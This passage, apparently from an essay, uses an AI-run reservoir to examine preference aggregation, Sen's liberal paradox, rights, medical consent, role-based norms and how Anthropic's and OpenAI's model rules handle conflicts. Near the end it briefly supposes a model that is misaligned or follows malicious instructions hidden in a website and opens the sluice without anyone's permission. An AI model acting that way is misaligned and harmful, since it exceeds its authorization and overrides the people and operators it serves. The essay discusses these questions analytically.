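2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
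3. Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads".

The ranking is a cycle, so whatever the AI chooses, another option ranks above it. Sen proved that any rule will sometimes produce such a cycle if it works for all preferences, respects unanimity and lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options. Dropping Arrow's independence condition doesn't prevent this, because the proof doesn't use it.

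The meter is no help either. Suppose it gives these readings on a common scale:

| | Prude | Lewd | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Lewd reads | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Nobody reads | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Prude has to read the book. If we triple Prude's numbers, "nobody reads" wins by 30 to 22. But "Lewd reads" can't win under any positive weights, because both men rank it below "Prude reads". Yet that outcome is what would happen if each man decided for himself, since Prude would decline the book and Lewd would pick it up. With the meter, the AI can work out whose private choice to override, but no positive weights will lead it to leave both choices alone.

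Under the unanimity principle, one option is better than another if everyone prefers it. This requires no comparison between people, but it is less safe than it looked because it counts every preference, including preferences about how somebody else lives. Harsanyi's theorem has unanimity as a premise, so an AI that accepts the theorem's premises can't also guarantee each person some choices that are theirs alone to make.

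Sen himself replied by weakening unanimity. Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book only because each wants to control what the other reads. If the AI ignores such wishes, it has no reason against letting Lewd read it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin also wanted to exclude "external" preferences, which concern what other people get, and Harsanyi came to exclude spite and envy. Excluding these preferences is appealing, but it requires the AI to know what a preference is about. Ben may want high water because he loves the look of it, or because it stops Ana ploughing. The AI should count the first reason and perhaps ignore the second, but Ben can't say which he has.

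The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed letting people waive their rights. Prude knows that if he refuses the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude would like even less than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right to refuse and reads the book. Sen objected that somebody would then have to check that Prude was really reading it, which would intrude on the private life that such rights are meant to protect.

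Robert Nozick took rights out of the social ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, and the ranking applies only to whatever their choices leave open. So Prude doesn't read the book and Lewd does. Both would have preferred the reverse, but nobody was entitled to impose it. This seems the cleanest reply, and it means openly accepting that respecting rights can leave everyone with less of what they want.

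Giving each person a say over their private sphere doesn't settle the dispute over the reservoir. Prude and Lewd could each have a say because some pairs of outcomes differed only in what one of them read. The choice between Lower and Keep affects both Ana and Ben, so the water level isn't in either one's private sphere, and somebody must decide who controls it before anyone can exercise a right over it. The seepage under Ben's house is different because, if nobody else lives there, whether to risk the foundations looks like his choice.

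### Rights as limits on sums

Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning that they limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, even the goal of having fewer rights violated. In a standard example, a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants and a healthy visitor whose organs would save them all. Killing the visitor would save more lives than it took, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong.

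John Rawls argued against adding up gains and losses across different people. One person can sensibly accept pain now for a greater benefit later, because the same person gets both. The visitor gets nothing from the five recoveries. The commenter who argued with Demski held a similar view, denying that an aggregation function could justify violating someone's preferences. Less strict versions of this view allow people to infringe a minor right in an emergency if they compensate the owner.

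Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, often reply that respecting rights gives better results than calculating case by case. For example, patients would avoid a hospital where surgeons calculated case by case whether to respect their rights. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. His argument has some force for an AI whose estimate of how much Ben cares could depend on which disasters it listed or which raters its developers hired. The AI would also repeat any mistake at every reservoir it ran. So even a consequentialist could tell the AI to leave certain choices to Ben, even when its calculations favor overriding him.

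But this argument for leaving Ben's door alone would disappear if the AI had a perfect meter and there were no bad effects on trust. Someone who believes in rights as limits thinks the AI would still have to leave the door alone because it belongs to Ben.

Consequentialists can also count violations of rights as bad results in themselves. An AI that did this would rarely violate a right, but it would violate one to prevent two similar violations by somebody else. Consequentialists ask how it can be wrong to minimise something so bad. Their opponents answer that the visitor has a claim on how the surgeon treats him, which the surgeon can't satisfy by preventing killings elsewhere. Neither side has found an argument that the other has to accept.

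### Refusal and presumed consent in medicine

Doctors and judges have had to decide where such limits lie. In 1978 Robert McFall, who was dying of a bone marrow disease, asked a Pennsylvania court to make his cousin David Shimp donate marrow. Shimp was the only promising donor McFall's doctors had found. Donating would have meant some pain and a small risk for Shimp, while McFall's life was at stake, so comparing their interests was about as easy as such comparisons get. The judge called Shimp's refusal morally indefensible but would not order the operation, and McFall died soon afterwards.

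Competent adults can also refuse treatment that would save their lives. The English judge Lord Donaldson wrote in 1992 that this right holds whether the patient's reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The court still let doctors give the patient in that case a blood transfusion, because illness and pressure from her mother had undermined her refusal. Under English law, patients are competent if they can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. An unwise choice doesn't by itself show that a patient isn't competent.

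Doctors will treat an unconscious patient without asking if waiting would be dangerous. American courts often explain this as presumed consent, while English law bases it on necessity and the patient's best interests. Evidence of what the patient wanted overrides the presumption. In 1979 a Canadian doctor gave blood to an unconscious crash victim, a Jehovah's Witness who carried a card refusing it. The courts awarded her $20,000 in damages, although the doctor may well have saved her life.

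Ben resembles the patient who is awake and clearly refuses but doesn't explain why. By the medical standard, the AI should make sure he has had the chance to learn what seepage does to foundations, and then leave his house alone. It shouldn't treat his inability to explain himself as a sign that he can't decide.

Presumed consent suits parties who give no answer, such as an infant, an animal or a neighbour the AI can't reach. Even for them, the AI would have less basis for presuming consent than a doctor has. Nearly everyone who arrives at a hospital unconscious would want to live, but the AI can't guess as safely what an unreachable neighbour wants from a reservoir.

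Ben could also consent in advance. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should actively help people to flourish, but acknowledges that this could become paternalistic. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to hold them to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces those goals. Ben might tell the AI in the spring to lower the water if cracks appear in his walls, then object in the autumn. The AI would then have both his earlier consent and his later refusal. Doctors usually follow the later wish of a patient who is still competent. That seems right for Ben too, unless he had asked the AI to ignore exactly this change of mind.

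None of this entitles Ben to have the reservoir kept high. A patient's right to refuse treatment covers the patient's own body, and the law protects a refusal less when it endangers others. Many countries, for example, let officials isolate a person with infectious tuberculosis who won't accept treatment. If the only way to lower the reservoir were to pump the water through Ben's kitchen, his refusal would carry something like the weight of Shimp's. As things are, Ana has as much right to object to high water as Ben has to object to low water.

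### Norms for a role

If neither sums nor private spheres settle who controls the water, the people around the reservoir could agree on rules for whoever runs it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose something like this for AI in general in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object to the common assumption that an AI serving many people should satisfy their aggregate preferences. People construct preferences out of reasons and values, so a ranking omits much of what matters to them. The preferences developers collect may be a poor guide to people's welfare or to what is morally acceptable. People may also gain by misreporting their preferences, and computing the best total may be infeasible.

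They add that pooling mixes what people want, all things considered, with what they think the rule should be. Ana may want the water lowered today and still agree that a reservoir keeper shouldn't lower it without warning. If a rater only picks the better answer, the developers can't tell these two judgements apart.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI follow standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated and agreed to. There would be many systems with different standards instead of one aligned with humanity as a whole. At the reservoir, the farmers and the people on the far shore might agree that the keeper lowers the water for three weeks in March, with ten days' notice, and otherwise keeps it high except in a flood. The AI would then override Ben every March without measuring how much he cares. It could also give him a better explanation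 than a sum of how strongly people care, provided that he had a real part in making the rule.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) illustrates the idea with hospitals. Nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians focus on diagnosis and treatment. Both accept principles such as respect for autonomy and avoiding harm. Averaging the two groups' preferences could blur the difference between their jobs, and an AI that assists nurses should arguably follow a nurse's standards.

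But the negotiators still face the earlier problems with bargaining. If high water continues until they agree, people like Ben have little reason to give up March. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards contractualism, which holds that a rule is fair if the people it affects could accept it. In T. M. Scanlon's well-known version, we test a rule by asking whether anyone has a stronger objection to it than others have to the alternatives. Somebody therefore still has to make an interpersonal comparison between a farmer's objection and Ben's, though it may help that they do this once, in public, and for kinds of people instead of for Ben in particular.

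Taking part is also a burden. Li warns that the quality of the rules may depend on whether a community has the institutions to run a fair process, so the method could widen existing inequalities. Li also describes research in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own, so a negotiation without them would have a different result. Ben might attend every meeting and still do badly, because people expect reasons in a negotiation and he has none to give. The others could let him reject a draft without explanation, but if one rejection could block it, he could keep rejecting drafts until he got whatever he wanted.

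Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, not as a decisive argument. Role-based rules look better than pooled ratings for a well-defined job like running a sluice. It is less clear who should negotiate the rules for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and at present its developer writes them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

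Anthropic's current rules for its Claude models, published in January 2026 as *Claude's Constitution*, rely mainly on judgement, with a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on authority. It ranks fixed "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, instructions from developers who build products on its models, instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz described an earlier version as a "5-level deontological chain of command", meaning one based more on rules than on results.

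When a user's goal conflicts with the user's own good, Anthropic and OpenAI generally want the model to voice its concerns and then respect the user's decision. Anthropic tells Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. OpenAI lets a model push back politely on a request that seems against the user's interests, as long as it respects the final decision.

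OpenAI is stricter about what a model does unasked. An agent that acts in the world must stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers what it may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. It may never leave that scope, even if doing so seems best for the user, but it can ask for a wider one. For example, if a user is having trouble with a colleague, the model may suggest what to do but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this rule to September 2025 and mention no changes to it through August 2026.

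So if Ben were the user, either company's model should tell him about his foundations and leave the sluice alone. This is close to the medical rule for competent patients. OpenAI also has separate rules for teenagers, which resemble a test of competence. Since December 2025 it has told its models to refuse to join teenagers in dangerous activities, and to encourage teenagers to involve a parent or another trusted adult when there is a credible risk.

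The companies differ more when a user's goal conflicts with other people's interests. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. Claude should decline when the risks clearly outweigh the benefits. It considers how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. It also considers whether it would cause the harm directly or only help someone else cause it. Opening the sluice for Ana would therefore need more justification than telling her how the valve works.

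That list doesn't include how strongly anyone prefers an outcome. Severity is related to strength of preference, since losing something one loves can be a psychological harm, which Anthropic counts. But Claude could easily miss a harm that Ben can't describe, and a person can want something desperately without suffering much for lack of it. Claude still has to make interpersonal comparisons, weighing harm to Ben against benefit to Ana, but Anthropic gives it no unit for doing so. The word "clearly" makes the standard a little like a rough comparison, in which the AI acts only when the answer doesn't depend on an exact rate.

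OpenAI also prohibits serious harm to others, and some of its root rules can't be overridden by any instruction. Beyond those rules, a model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and that disturb other people as little as possible. If the user's goals are unclear, it should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause. But a model must not act on its own initiative to enforce law or morality. OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. An instruction's place in that chain depends on who gave it, regardless of how much they care.

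The verdict on the reservoir therefore depends largely on who Ana and Ben are to the AI. Suppose a water company has deployed it:

| Arrangement | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The company says to keep the water high, and Ana asks for it lower | Keep | Keep, unless this does serious harm |
| The company lets Ana set the level, and Ben is an outsider | Lower, with as little disturbance to Ben as possible | Lower, unless the harm to Ben clearly outweighs the benefit |
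| The company lets both set the level | No clear answer | Claude's judgement |

The last row is the original dispute, which neither company seems to have had in mind when writing its rules. Both say that a later instruction generally replaces an earlier one of equal rank. That is sensible when one person changes their mind, but if Ana and Ben shared a conversation, a model that followed the rule literally would give the water to whoever typed last. A careful model would probably ask the company instead, and the company would then have to compare Ana with Ben.

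Anthropic distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from people like Ben in the middle row, whose interests it should only take into account. If Ana used Claude to negotiate a payment with Ben, Claude should be honest and considerate towards him, but it shouldn't represent him. Ben would still be bargaining without help against someone who had it.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the rules describe. Anthropic calls training difficult, and OpenAI warns that a model might pursue the wrong objective because it is misaligned, misunderstands its task or follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. Any of these faults could lead a model to open the sluice without permission from Ana, Ben or the water company.
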